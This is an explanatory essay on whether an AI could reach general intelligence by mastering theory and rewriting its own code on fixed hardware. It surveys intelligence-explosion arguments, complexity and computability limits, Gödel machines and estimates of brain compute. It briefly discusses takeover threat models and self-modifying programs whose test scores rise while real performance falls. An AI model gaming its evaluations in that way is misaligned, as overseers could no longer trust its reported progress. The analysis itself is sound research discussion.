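# Could an AI reach general intelligence by mastering theory and rewriting its own code, without more hardware?

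## The claim and what would count as reaching general intelligence without more hardware

In recursive self-improvement, a system improves its own ability to make further improvements. Researchers have discussed it since the 1960s as a possible route to very capable artificial intelligence (AI). By 2026, the companies building the leading AI systems were using those systems to write most of their code.

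In a strong version of the idea, an AI could reach general intelligence without more chips if it mastered abstract knowledge, such as mathematics and physics, and could rewrite its own code. It could work out how the world behaves by simulating it internally, or keep finding better ways to use the processors it already has. General intelligence here means the ability to do most intellectual tasks that people can do, including new ones. The hypothesis matters to anyone who expects a limited supply of chips to limit what AI can do.

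### Good's argument and seed AI

The statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Ord (2026) spells out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this process has to repeat, which Good left implicit. Each system has to build one that is better than itself at AI research as well as at other things.

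This argument supports the hypothesis less than it seems to. It begins with a machine that has already passed general intelligence, so it describes what might happen afterwards, not how to reach that point. Good also did not hold the hardware fixed. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". Three years earlier, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) had described engineers building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard and then, at many times the expense, one with that of a baby. A little more money would bring them to the level of the baby Newton. Once that machine had been educated and had learned how it was built, its makers could have it design a successor that was both larger and "far more economical". Good even suggested letting a machine improve itself by growing larger, in case it was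 too selfish to design its own replacement.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, shifted attention from machines to code. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), he defined a seed AI as an AI designed for self-understanding, self-modification and recursive self-improvement. *Seed AI*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, describes the stronger, popular version of the idea, in which a program starts with minimal intelligence and rewrites its own source code, without human help, until it reaches human level or beyond.

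Neither Good nor Yudkowsky argued that software alone would be enough. Yudkowsky wrote that a seed AI becomes useful only once it has some intelligence to work with, and he called recursive self-improvement "not a cheap way to achieve AI". He expected human programmers to do nearly all the work in the early stages, while the young system tuned small parts of itself against clear measures that the programmers supplied. He also listed the ability to absorb new hardware among an AI's advantages over a brain, and supposed that a project with an important result might win funding for hundreds of times as much computing power.

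### How recursive self-improvement differs from learning

Any program that learns gets better with experience. To see what recursion adds, it helps to separate the thing that improves from the mechanism that improves it. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, call that mechanism the improver. It proposes changes, evaluates them, selects among them and applies the ones it keeps. They write one round of improvement as

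*X*ₖ₊₁ = *I*ₖ(*X*ₖ; *Φ*ₖ)

where *X*ₖ is the thing under improvement at version *k*, *Φ*ₖ is the feedback on how well it works, and *I*ₖ is the improver. In ordinary training, *X* is the set of numbers inside a model, which engineers call its parameters, and the improver is a training procedure that stays the same from one round to the next. The process becomes recursive when the improver is itself among the things that change, and when the new improver finds improvements better than the old one did.

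Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, illustrates the difference with a program that optimises other programs for speed. Suppose a programmer runs it on its own source code. The first pass might make it 20 percent faster and the second pass 3 percent, and after a few more passes the gains fall to zero. The faster version does the same job sooner, but it knows no tricks that the slower version lacked, so it soon runs out of things to change. Yampolskiy also excludes purchases. A system that buys more memory performs better without becoming any better at improving itself, whereas a system that engineers a faster type of memory would meet his definition. (Under the hypothesis even that would not count, because somebody would still have to build the new memory.)

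An improver that stays fixed can still make large gains. Yudkowsky gives the example of human culture, where each piece of knowledge makes the next easier to acquire, so knowledge has grown exponentially while human brains have stayed essentially the same. He calls this weak self-improvement, and calls self-improvement strong only when its gains make the improver more intelligent. By that standard, nearly all present self-improving language-model systems are weak, according to *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026), which found no deployed system that had convincingly become strong. This counts more against predictions of runaway growth than against the hypothesis, because a weak process could still reach general intelligence if its gains lasted long enough.

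The phrase "rewriting its own code" also needs a broad reading. A modern AI model's abilities are mostly stored in its parameters, which editing the source code does not change until somebody trains the model again. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a loop of recursive improvement can run through AI agents, human researchers, automated tests and computing infrastructure, with no single program editing itself. Ord likewise counts both a system that improves its own files and one that builds an entirely new successor. On this reading, the hypothesis covers an AI that designs a better training method and uses existing chips to train its replacement.

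### What counts as general intelligence

According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) in a 1997 paper, and Shane Legg coined it independently in 2001. Definitions since then have differed mainly in which humans they use as the standard. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, defines AGI as a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult as the standard and tests for it across ten domains, including reasoning, memory and perception. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of 2025, scored 57 percent on that test; it was strong on knowledge but very weak at storing long-term memories. Newer models have since overtaken it, but its uneven results show why a test of generality has to cover a wide range of abilities.

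*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects to every definition of this kind. It argues that people differ too much to supply a fixed reference point, and that each person's competence fits the narrow range of tasks their surroundings and culture present, so "human-level" is a sociological comparison rather than a formal property. This is a serious problem for proving theorems about general intelligence, but less so for judging the hypothesis, which needs only a rough bar. That bar must cover many fields, because the most likely mistake is to take brilliance in one field for generality. Genewein and colleagues accept a rough bar for a similar reason. Their formal guide, the Legg–Hutter score, averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks, giving simpler tasks more weight. It places systems on a continuum with no natural threshold at the human level.

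Running more copies of an AI system does not make it more general. Ord distinguishes an efficiency explosion, in which AI work of the same quality rapidly becomes cheaper and more plentiful, from an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems become more capable. A company whose software lets it run a thousand times as many copies of a model on the same chips gains a lot of labour, which might help it build a more general system.

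### Four claims inside the hypothesis

The hypothesis combines four claims, and evidence for one of them does not carry over to the rest:

- Mastery of theory is enough by itself to make a system generally intelligent.
- A system can replace observation of the world with internal simulation.
- Better code yields more capability on the same chips.
- A system can pass the limits of its hardware.

Recent successes in mathematics seem to support the claim about theory. AI runs have already proved that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. But Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, expect that AI could become superhuman in mathematics long before it does so in general. Skill at proof is therefore weak evidence of general intelligence, and a supporter of the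 claim would have to show that the skill transfers to fields where nobody can check an answer by logic alone.

Internal simulation requires a world model, an internal representation that lets a system predict what would happen if it acted. The model has to match the actual world, and running it takes computation. A supporter of the claim therefore has to explain where the system would get the correct details and how the available chips could run the simulation.

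The case for better code is much stronger. Genewein and colleagues describe better algorithms as having the same net effect as adding hardware, and several research groups have measured that effect. Researchers still disagree about how far it can go without new chips.

The claim that an AI could pass its hardware limits by rewriting its code is false on one reading and open on another. It is false if it means that a program could make a processor exceed its top speed or store more bits than its memory holds. As Chan and colleagues observe, physical hardware "can only operate so fast". But the claim could also mean that present software uses chips badly and that much better software would reach general intelligence on the same chips. Better software can do the same work in far fewer operations. For example, a program that adds the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 one at a time performs 999,999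 additions, while a program that uses the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2 needs one addition, one multiplication and one division. This second reading can't be ruled out in advance, because it depends on how much waste there is to remove.

### Why the starting point matters

People who discuss the hypothesis often have different systems in mind.

The most demanding version of the claim starts with a system that has learned nothing. It must learn about the world entirely through its own reasoning or observations, and it has little intelligence with which to improve itself. The mathematician John von Neumann suspected that there is a threshold of complexity above which a machine can build others more complex than itself, and below which it can build only simpler ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that something similar may hold for self-improving AI, though nobody has a scale for measuring the threshold.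 Yudkowsky conceded that starting from an unintelligent core is possible in theory, since evolution started that way, but evolution took a very long time.

A model already trained on human text is in a much better position. It has learned from a written record of what other people saw, measured and tried, and somebody has already done the computation needed to train it. If such a model reached general intelligence without sensors or laboratories, it would have needed no further observation. That would be remarkable, but a weaker result than reaching general intelligence from pure theory.

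Chan and colleagues start from a later point, with AI that does AI research at expert level. They estimate that OpenAI has the computing power to generate about 10^13 tokens (short pieces of text) a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models used about 5 × 10^5 tokens on work that would take a person a day. Dividing the two gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with an uncertainty of about tenfold in either direction. This assumes that expert-level systems would need about as much computing power to run as present ones. With a workforce of that size, most of the argument is about how fast progress would be, and in particular whether each improvement would make the next one easier.

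This starting point also assumes much of what the hypothesis is meant to show, since expert research already requires planning, judgement and the invention of new methods. It leaves unexplained how ability would spread to other fields. AI agents can quickly test whether a change to AI software worked, but Chan and colleagues expect progress in a field such as biology to depend more on slow and costly feedback from the real world. Late-2026 systems fall between the model trained on text and the expert researcher. They carry out major parts of AI research but still fail at some debugging problems that experienced people can solve.

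### Fixed chips still perform more computation every day

Fixed hardware means a constant stock of chips, but the total computation they perform keeps growing as they run. The standard unit of computation is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic operation on a computer. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second.

Developers use computation mainly for training, inference and experiments. Training adjusts a model's parameters until it performs well. Inference is running the finished model to produce answers, including any work it does as an automated researcher. Experiments test research ideas, usually on smaller models, before a full training run.

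A company with 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 FLOP/s, could perform 10^20 FLOP/s in total. A training run that needs 10^26 FLOP would then take 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days, if every chip worked at full capacity. Real runs lose time while chips wait for data and for one another. At 40 percent of capacity, the same run would take 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. At that rate, the company could complete twelve such runs in sequence in a year, or use the whole year's computation, about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, for a single larger run, without buying more chips. Running the chips for longer does not add memory, however, so the number of chips still limits the size of the model the company can conveniently hold and run.

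The three uses share the same chips. If the company gave half its chips to running automated researchers and a quarter to experiments, the training run would take about 116 days on the remaining quarter, instead of 29 on the full stock. An experiment using 10^24 FLOP, one-hundredth of the training run's computation, would take a little over a day on the experimental quarter, so the researchers could complete about a hundred in sequence during the training run. Software that halved the computation needed for training would cut the 116 days to 58, but it would not speed up the experiments unless they also needed less computation.

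## Whether mathematics forbids a program from making itself smarter

A theorem that ruled out self-improvement would make it unnecessary to measure how well present software uses its chips, and several people have proposed one. In *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, Yampolskiy collects more than a dozen obstacles, some from mathematical logic and others practical, such as the build-up of undetected bugs. Several rest on sound theorems that limit what a self-improving program can know or guarantee, but none of them shows that such a program must stop short of general intelligence.

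Many of the obstacles apply to every computer, whatever software it runs. For example, no program can tell, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop (the halting problem). *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, reports that a system that revises itself a finite number of times stays within the same class of computable problems. But nobody has shown that people can solve problems outside that class. General intelligence only has to match what people can do, so a limit that people share doesn't rule it out.

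### The argument from complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of an output is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A million zeros have low complexity because a very short program can print them. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because no program that prints them is much shorter than the full list.

The LessWrong post *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* quotes an argument that a Twitter user called Anton built on this idea. Anton defines intelligence as the ability to predict the world. He reasons that a more intelligent program must be more complex, because it captures more of the world's complexity. He concludes that a program cannot write a more intelligent program, because it cannot write one more complex than itself.

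The claim about writing programs is nearly true, and the proof is short. Suppose that a program *P* takes no input and writes a program *Q*. Take the shortest description of *P* and add the instruction "run this and print what it writes". Together they form a complete description of *Q*. If *K* stands for Kolmogorov complexity, then

*K*(*Q*) ≤ *K*(*P*) + *c*

where *c* is the length of the added instruction, which is the same for every *P*. If *P* has a complexity of a million bits and the instruction takes 100, *Q* cannot exceed 1,000,100 bits, however long *P* runs.

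The small excess can build up over generations. McCabe (2008), writing on SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI, quotes an example from another member, Peter de Blanc. A machine copies itself and adds one to a model number stored in the copy, and each copy does the same. This produces infinitely many different machines, but only finitely many programs fall below any given level of complexity, so at some point a machine must produce one more complex than itself.

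This growth is extremely slow. To describe the *n*th machine, one need only describe the first and state *n*, which takes about log₂ *n* bits. Yampolskiy reports that the programmer Matt Mahoney derived a bound of the same form for self-improving programs. Mahoney represents a goal as a function that scores a program's output. Roughly, one program improves on another if it scores higher after the same running time, and the process is recursive if each program writes the next. The complexity of the *n*th version is then O(log *n*), meaning it grows no faster than a fixed multiple of log *n*. Stating the number of rounds takes about 20 bits after a million rounds and about 30 after a billion. Yampolskiy infers that a self-improving program could gain only very little knowledge in practice.

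### Why low complexity does not mean low ability

Anton's argument fails because a better predictor need not be more complex. *Contra Anton* replies that an ideal reasoner could be quite a short program that starts with a simple rule for assigning probabilities and updates them on evidence. A bad reasoner can be far more complex, because a full description of it has to include all its mistakes. One commenter compares two programs that predict the path of a ball thrown on the Moon. The first stores a hundred measured positions and draws straight lines between them. The second uses the equation of a parabola, which is simpler and predicts better.

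Part of the argument still holds. If a program were already the shortest possible at its level of accuracy, any more accurate program would have to be at least as complex. A human-written seed AI would be very unlikely to meet that condition. Another commenter cites a theorem that a program must be highly complex to learn to predict every sequence up to a high level of complexity, but that task is much harder than anything people do.

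Yudkowsky answers a more careful version of the argument in *Complexity and Intelligence*. The argument is that an AI has to take in complexity through its sensors to get better at mathematics, because a program that solved the halting problem for every program up to *N* bits would need a complexity of nearly *N* bits itself. But a program that stored a large file of random digits would become more complex without being able to solve anything new. Yudkowsky also imagines a 400-bit program with unlimited memory that simulates a universe in which civilisations evolve and study mathematics for trillions of years. By definition, everything in that universe taken together has a complexity of at most 400 bits.

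Kolmogorov complexity also doesn't measure running time, which is often what a self-improving program would reduce. For example, two programs can print the 100th Fibonacci number, in a sequence where each number is the sum of the two before it. The slow program recalculates the previous two numbers from scratch every time it needs them. This takes about 5.7 × 10^20 additions, or some 18,000 years at a billion a second. The fast program keeps the last two numbers in memory and needs 99 additions, which take about a tenth of a microsecond at the same rate. Both programs fit in a few lines and print the same number, so the complexity of their output is identical. An AI that replaced the slow program with the fast one would run far faster on the same chip without breaking Mahoney's bound.

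Mahoney recognised part of this problem. In a message that Denis (2008), another SL4 member, quoted in reply, he accepted that his definitions do not distinguish a program that rewrites itself from one that does better with more time. His bound therefore also applies to a program that never changes its code.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure that does take computation into account. Epiplexity is the amount of structure an observer with limited computing power can learn from data. They tested it on cellular automata, rows of on-off cells in which each cell changes according to its own state and the states of its two neighbours. They ran three equally short rules for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells, then trained language models to predict the last row from the first. The models quickly learned all there was to learn from rule 15, made no progress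 on rule 30, and kept improving on rule 54 as they received more computation. Computation can therefore produce learnable structure from a short rule, but whether it does depends on the rule.

The complexity bound still limits what a program can work out. A sealed program cannot work out the height of a particular mountain it has no data about, because the laws of physics allow many different mountains. Yudkowsky likewise grants that looking at the stars tells an observer where in the universe it is. But a model trained on human text has already taken in many such facts, and McCabe calls the issue moot for real devices because their input is so complex.

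Yudkowsky's reply also assumes unlimited memory and time, which fixed hardware cannot provide, and he concedes that a mind running on a laptop might be much more limited. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* reports an argument by Tom Schaul, an AI researcher, that an agent in a closed system can master any capability if it has informative feedback, broad enough experience and sufficient capacity. The chips determine the capacity, so the force of the complexity argument depends on the hardware. The same survey reports a result by Hector Zenil that self-training of the kind used for language models cannot keep improving indefinitely unless it has a continuing outside signal or builds symbolic models. A program could stop improving for this reason and still satisfy the hypothesis if it reached general intelligence first.

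### Judging whether a change is an improvement

A self-improving program has to choose which changes to keep. By Rice's theorem, no program can correctly decide for every possible program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. The theorem applies to the property "better than the present version".

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) shows why with an example. An automatic gate must accept or reject every proposed update. Somebody writes an update that runs the gate on its own code, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. The gate must either accept a bad update or reject a good one. The gate still fails if it can make random choices but must keep its chance of error below a fixed limit, or if it only has to find one good update in a list.

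Moser and colleagues show that no judge can always stop and be right about every program, but they stress that this does not rule out self-improvement. Human programmers improve software without such a judge, by testing it. A gate that stops each test after a fixed time and checks a limited number of updates can reliably find one that raises the test score, if any of them does. The trick update then fails because it cannot run the whole gate within its own time limit.

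A program's test score can still rise while its real performance falls. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which this happens every time. In their example with ten tasks, the original program solves all ten, but too slowly for the test to count any. Each update makes the program fast on one more task and unable to solve another. After five updates, the test score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks the program can solve has fallen from 10 to 5. An occasional test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

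The computation needed to judge programs can also cancel the gain from self-improvement. In *A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency*, Wang (2018) simulated a system in which each program proposes others, and the system switches whenever a proposal scores better. The number of steps it needed to find the best program grew only with the logarithm of the number of programs, up to about a million of them. But the score measured how many steps each program was from the best one, and Wang had to compute the scores in advance, which took longer than checking every program.

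Löb's theorem limits what a formal system can prove about its own reliability. Suppose a system strong enough for arithmetic can prove "if this statement is provable in the system, it is true". By Löb's theorem, it can then prove the statement itself. A system that could prove this about every statement could therefore prove everything, including falsehoods. This makes it hard for an AI that acts only on proofs to approve a successor that reasons from the same axioms. The AI would have to prove that whatever the successor proves is true, which it cannot do if the axioms are consistent.

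The AI could still prove many useful things about a successor, such as that a new sorting routine always gives the same result as the old one. It could also rely on tests. Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring only approximate trust in the successor over a limited number of steps. A related result in *The Relativity of AGI* is that an agent with limited resources cannot in general certify from the inside that it has become generally intelligent, although it could still become so.

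Other entries in Yampolskiy's list describe design difficulties. A change might make a system better at chess but worse at poker, so its designers need some measure of overall performance. Small bugs might pass every test and build up over many versions. He also cites the "no free lunch" theorems, under which no search method beats any other on average across all possible problems. Real problems are a small and much more regular subset of these, and people already use search methods that work well on them.

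### Whether a system can understand and surpass itself

Yampolskiy also describes an infinite regress. A system that models itself completely needs all its memory for the model, which leaves no room to record the result. Any memory it adds becomes part of the system, so the model has to include that too.

A machine's memory cannot hold a complete, current copy of itself and still have room to spare. But a program's code usually takes up much less space than everything the machine holds while the program is running. The logician Stephen Kleene proved that a program can be built to obtain its own source code. Zhang and colleagues use this theorem to construct a program that simulates itself for a fixed number of steps, a limit their construction requires. Self-improvement seldom needs even that much self-knowledge, since a program can replace one component and compare the results.

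Yampolskiy then offers a proof by contradiction. Suppose a program cannot solve a problem, but rewrites itself and then solves it. The rewriting was part of how it reached the solution, so the original program could solve the problem after all. He concludes that an agent able to produce a more intelligent agent must already be as capable as the new one. *Is there a model for RSI?* (Mahoney, 2008) lists a similar objection, that an agent able to produce or test a more intelligent one "would already be that smart".

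The proof uses "cannot solve" in two senses. Suppose a program needs ten days for each problem of a certain kind, but could spend one day writing a new version that needs only one day per problem. Its present code cannot solve such a problem within five days, but if it rewrites itself first, it has the answer after two. The proof reaches a contradiction only if "cannot" covers everything the program might do after changing itself, and in that sense the starting assumption was false. Over 100 days, the old code would solve ten problems, while the program would solve 99 if it rewrote itself first. It makes little sense to call the two versions equally capable just because one could turn into the other.

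Mahoney's point about testing fails for a different reason. A weak chess player can find out which of two programs is stronger by having them play each other. Many other tasks have answers that are much easier to check than to find.

### The Gödel machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist, designed a program that meets the problem of judgement directly. The Gödel machine, as Schmidhuber, in *Completely Self-referential Optimal Reinforcement Learners*, describes it, rewrites any part of its own code as soon as it has proved that the rewrite is useful. It works as follows:

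1. The machine starts with a problem solver, which does its ordinary work, and a proof searcher. Its programmers supply axioms that describe its hardware, initial code, environment and rewards.
2. While the problem solver works, the proof searcher tries out ways of proving statements about possible rewrites.
3. It looks for a proof that carrying out a particular rewrite at a stated time would give a higher expected reward than continuing to search.
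4. If it finds a valid proof before that time, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace the proof searcher itself.
5. The new software continues from there.

If *u* is the expected reward over the rest of the machine's life and *t*₁ is the stated time, the proof must establish that

*u*(rewrite at *t*₁) > *u*(continue searching at *t*₁)

Continuing to search includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later. A valid proof that a rewrite is better than continuing to search therefore shows that waiting is not worth it. This is why Schmidhuber could call each rewrite globally optimal, provided that the axioms are consistent and the reward is formally defined.

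This guarantee makes the machine very conservative. In a passage quoted by *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026), Schmidhuber accepts that if nobody can prove or disprove that a rewrite is useful, the machine "will therefore simply ignore it". Moser and colleagues show that any test for accepting rewrites that relies on proofs in a fixed system will miss infinitely many real improvements. Even a rewrite with a valid proof may only make better use of the resources the machine already has. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) distinguishes a proof that a change raises the reward from a proof that the agent can now do something beyond its resources.

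The search for proofs also takes an enormous amount of computation. Schmidhuber's searcher builds on a method that the mathematician Leonid Levin published in 1973 for problems whose answers are easy to check. The method, called Levin search, runs all possible programs side by side and halves a program's share of the time for each extra bit of length. If the program that solves the problem is *L* bits long, the search takes roughly 2^*L* times as long as that program would alone. For a 100-bit program, about as long as a dozen typed characters, the factor is 1.3 × 10^30. Even if the program finished in a single step, a company performing 10^20 operations per second would need about 400 years to find it.

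Marcus Hutter, another computer scientist, extended the idea in 2002. His algorithm searches for proofs that one program solves a problem correctly and faster than another. After a start-up time that does not depend on the size of the problem, it takes at most about five times as long as the fastest program whose correctness and speed can be proved. A short, fixed program can therefore come close to the best possible program for a task, which is further evidence that mathematics does not rule out the hypothesis. But the start-up time is so long that nobody could use the algorithm on a realistic problem.

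### Whether AI theorem provers make such proofs practical

AI systems can now find proofs far more efficiently than by searching through all possibilities. They prove hard theorems in mathematics, and *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) applies the same approach to ordinary software, using Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. These systems avoid much of the searching that made the Gödel machine impractical, at least for some kinds of rewrite. For instance, an AI could rewrite a slow part of its training code, prove that the new version gives the same results and measure how much faster it runs.

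Proving that a new training method will make a model better at biology is much harder. Somebody would first have to describe the training data, the future tasks and the relevant parts of the world in axioms, and a better theorem prover cannot supply correct ones. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) points out that formal proofs of improvement are also hard to obtain for learning systems evaluated through noisy observations.

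They replace the proof with a statistical test, which has to control the risk of error over the whole run. If each test has a 5 percent chance of accepting a useless change, about five will get through for every hundred tested. Their system therefore checks each proposal separately from the process that generated it, and gives each check only part of a fixed total allowance for error. A smaller allowance lets fewer bad changes through but misses more good ones and requires more testing. The Darwin Gödel Machine, another system that rewrites its own code, also relies on test scores instead of proofs.

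### The conjectured introspection threshold

Zhang and colleagues (2026) ask what a program would need to keep improving itself. They construct a program that reads its own source code, simulates itself for a limited number of steps, evaluates the result and writes a successor. They prove that a chain of such rewrites can reach any program. With the right evaluator and method of modification, their construction is equivalent to a Gödel machine.

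The proof that every program is reachable has little bearing on what a program can achieve on fixed hardware. In the proof, the evaluator accepts every change, and the program tries every possible string of code, shortest first, until it reaches the desired one. Trying all the 100-bit strings would take about 10^30 rewrites.

Zhang and colleagues conjecture that an AI can keep improving itself without human help once its introspection, meaning its ability to simulate its own operations, passes a certain threshold, and that below this threshold self-improvement stalls or goes wrong. They prove that a self-contained program able to make any chosen change to itself must hold a full description of itself and a way to run that description, but they have not proved that such a program would become more capable. In their view, nobody has shown that present language models meet the requirement, partly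 because a model's parameters take up far more space than the text it can read at once.

A system needs to contain a description of itself only when nobody gives it its own code. An AI company can give its model the training code, the parameter files and the results of earlier experiments, and the model can then work on a successor.

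## How much intelligence existing hardware could support

Mathematical results neither prove nor rule out the hypothesis, so its plausibility depends largely on what existing chips could do with the best possible program. The human brain is a benchmark because it is generally intelligent and runs on about 20 watts. If existing chips can perform as many operations per second as it takes to do what the brain does, the main thing missing is the right program.

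### How much computation the brain needs

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and tried four methods of estimating the computation needed. The method he trusts most counts signals between brain cells. Neurons send electrical pulses, called spikes, to other neurons through connections called synapses. The brain has roughly 10^11 neurons and 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. If each neuron spikes 0.1 to 1 times per second, then 10^13 to 10^15 spikes cross synapses every second. Carlsmith assumes that modeling the effect of each one takes 1 to 100 FLOP, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He gets the same range for modeling whether each neuron fires, assuming this takes 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron.

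A second method takes a part of the brain whose function computers can imitate, and scales up. The third uses the brain's energy supply to set a ceiling, and the fourth compares how fast brains and computers move information around. The results differ widely:

| Basis of the estimate | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|
| Signals between cells | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Retina, if it only detects edges and motion | 10^12 to 10^15 |
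| Retina, from neural networks that predict its output | 10^16 to 10^20 |
| Visual cortex, from image-recognition networks | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Energy supply of 20 watts (a ceiling) | 10^19 to 7 × 10^21 |
| Movement of information | from under 10^14 to 3 × 10^17 |

The two estimates from the retina show why the methods give different results. The lower one leaves out much of what the retina does, such as anticipating motion and adapting to changes in light. The higher one counts every operation in an artificial network, which may do far more arithmetic than the job requires. Scaling up from the retina to the whole brain multiplies either estimate by anywhere from a thousand to a million, depending on whether one compares mass, neurons, synapses or energy use.

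Neuroscientists cannot reliably measure what a neuron computes in a living brain, so they don't know which details a model can leave out. Scaling up one very detailed network model of a single neuron to the whole brain would give an estimate of about 10^21 FLOP/s.

Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and sees a less than 10 percent chance that the task requires more than 10^21 FLOP/s. He is estimating a sufficient amount, and the minimum may be much lower. He compares this to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many are enough, though a better design might use fewer.

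### Comparing a brain with a company's chips

The company imagined earlier had 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 FLOP/s. On Carlsmith's central estimate, that is enough arithmetic for 100,000 brains. If each brain needed 10^17 FLOP/s, it would be enough for 1,000, and at 10^13 it would be enough for 10 million. If a brain needed 10^21, all the chips together could run only one, at a tenth of its natural speed.

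A similar calculation estimates how much computation human learning takes. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so a brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s performs about 10^24 FLOP while growing up and becoming an expert. That is one-hundredth of a training run of 10^26 FLOP. The company could perform 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours at 40 percent of capacity, if the work could be split among all the chips. Carlsmith's full range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s gives 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP, so even the highest estimate does not exceed the training run.

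This is good evidence that a much better learning method could exist. But the calculation leaves out the computation that went into designing the brain. Evolution shaped the newborn brain over a vast number of earlier lives, and a million lifetimes at 10^24 FLOP each would come to 10^30 FLOP, or ten thousand of the company's training runs. An AI would need an equally good starting design, though it would not have to repeat evolution to get one.

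The brain's inherited design is at least compact, because it has to fit in the genome. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, puts the limit at about a billion bits. But a compact program can still be extremely hard to find. Levin search, for example, is hopeless for a program of even 100 bits. Human and AI researchers search far more cleverly, but they can't work out where to look just from knowing that the brain exists.

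### Byrnes's case for a single gaming card

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2023) gives a 75 percent chance that one high-end gaming PC of January 2023 could run, at human speed, an AI as good at science as John von Neumann. The PC would contain an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, which performs 8.3 × 10^13 floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). He assumes that researchers already know how to build such an AI and have had about three years to make it efficient.

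Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's count of spikes but prefers the lower figures for synapses and firing rates, and allows one FLOP per spike. This gives at most 10^14 FLOP/s, close to what the card can do. He thinks even this is too high, because it includes the computation needed to imitate neurons when only their function matters. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two numbers much faster than it can simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator multiplying them. Byrnes guesses that writing the brain's learning method directly for a chip would reduce the computation by a factor of perhaps 100.

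His argument about memory is more surprising. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, but he estimates that an adult stores only about 10 gigabytes of information:

1. At least a tenth of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, mainly stores the kind of knowledge that a language model also holds, such as vocabulary and facts.
2. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, would probably fit in 100 gigabytes after compression.
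3. Byrnes guesses that GPT-3 holds 100 times as much of this knowledge as any person, so a person's share would take about 1 gigabyte.
4. If the rest of the cortex stores information at the same density, the total is about 10 gigabytes.

The card can read 1,000 gigabytes a second from its memory, so it could go through everything such a person knows 100 times a second.

In 2024, Byrnes raised his ceiling to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised some 9,000 books. He kept his forecast, saying he had already allowed for errors of this size. But a mind that needed close to 100 gigabytes would not fit in the card's 24 gigabytes of memory, and even a card with enough memory could read all that data only ten times a second.

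Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) proposes that something like one gaming card would also be enough for training. He argues that the cortex is a largely uniform learning system, repeated about 100 million times. Humans invented farming, computers and rockets with the same brain design that evolved on the African savannah. Byrnes infers that intelligence has a fairly simple core, which language models lack and which somebody will eventually discover.

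Byrnes expects training to take perhaps a couple of weeks, which is harder to reconcile with his own numbers. At 10^14 FLOP/s, thirty years of learning comes to 10^23 FLOP, which would take one card about 38 years. Finishing in a couple of weeks would require about a thousand cards, or a learning method that uses far less compute than his upper limit.

### Objections to the small estimate

A commenter on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* objected that a graphics card reaches its top speed only on dense arithmetic, which uses nearly every number in a large grid. Brain connections are sparse, so most of the multiplications on a card imitating them would be by zero. The commenter put the real requirement at 10^17 FLOP/s and added that fetching the connection strengths from memory would take 100 cards, however fast each could calculate.

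Another commenter, an engineer who works on AI chips, calculated that 68 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, at one byte per connection, would fill 68 terabytes. Storing that would take about 960 data-centre processors and cost around $50 million, including the other equipment.

Byrnes replied that both objections assume a program that copies the brain connection by connection. A hundred neighbouring neurons may together do one simple job that a programmer could write in a few instructions. He also thinks that many synapses hold copies of the same information, because the brain has to store information wherever it uses it. A third commenter answered that learning may require spare capacity, even if the finished knowledge would fit in much less space. Nobody can settle this disagreement without knowing the algorithm.

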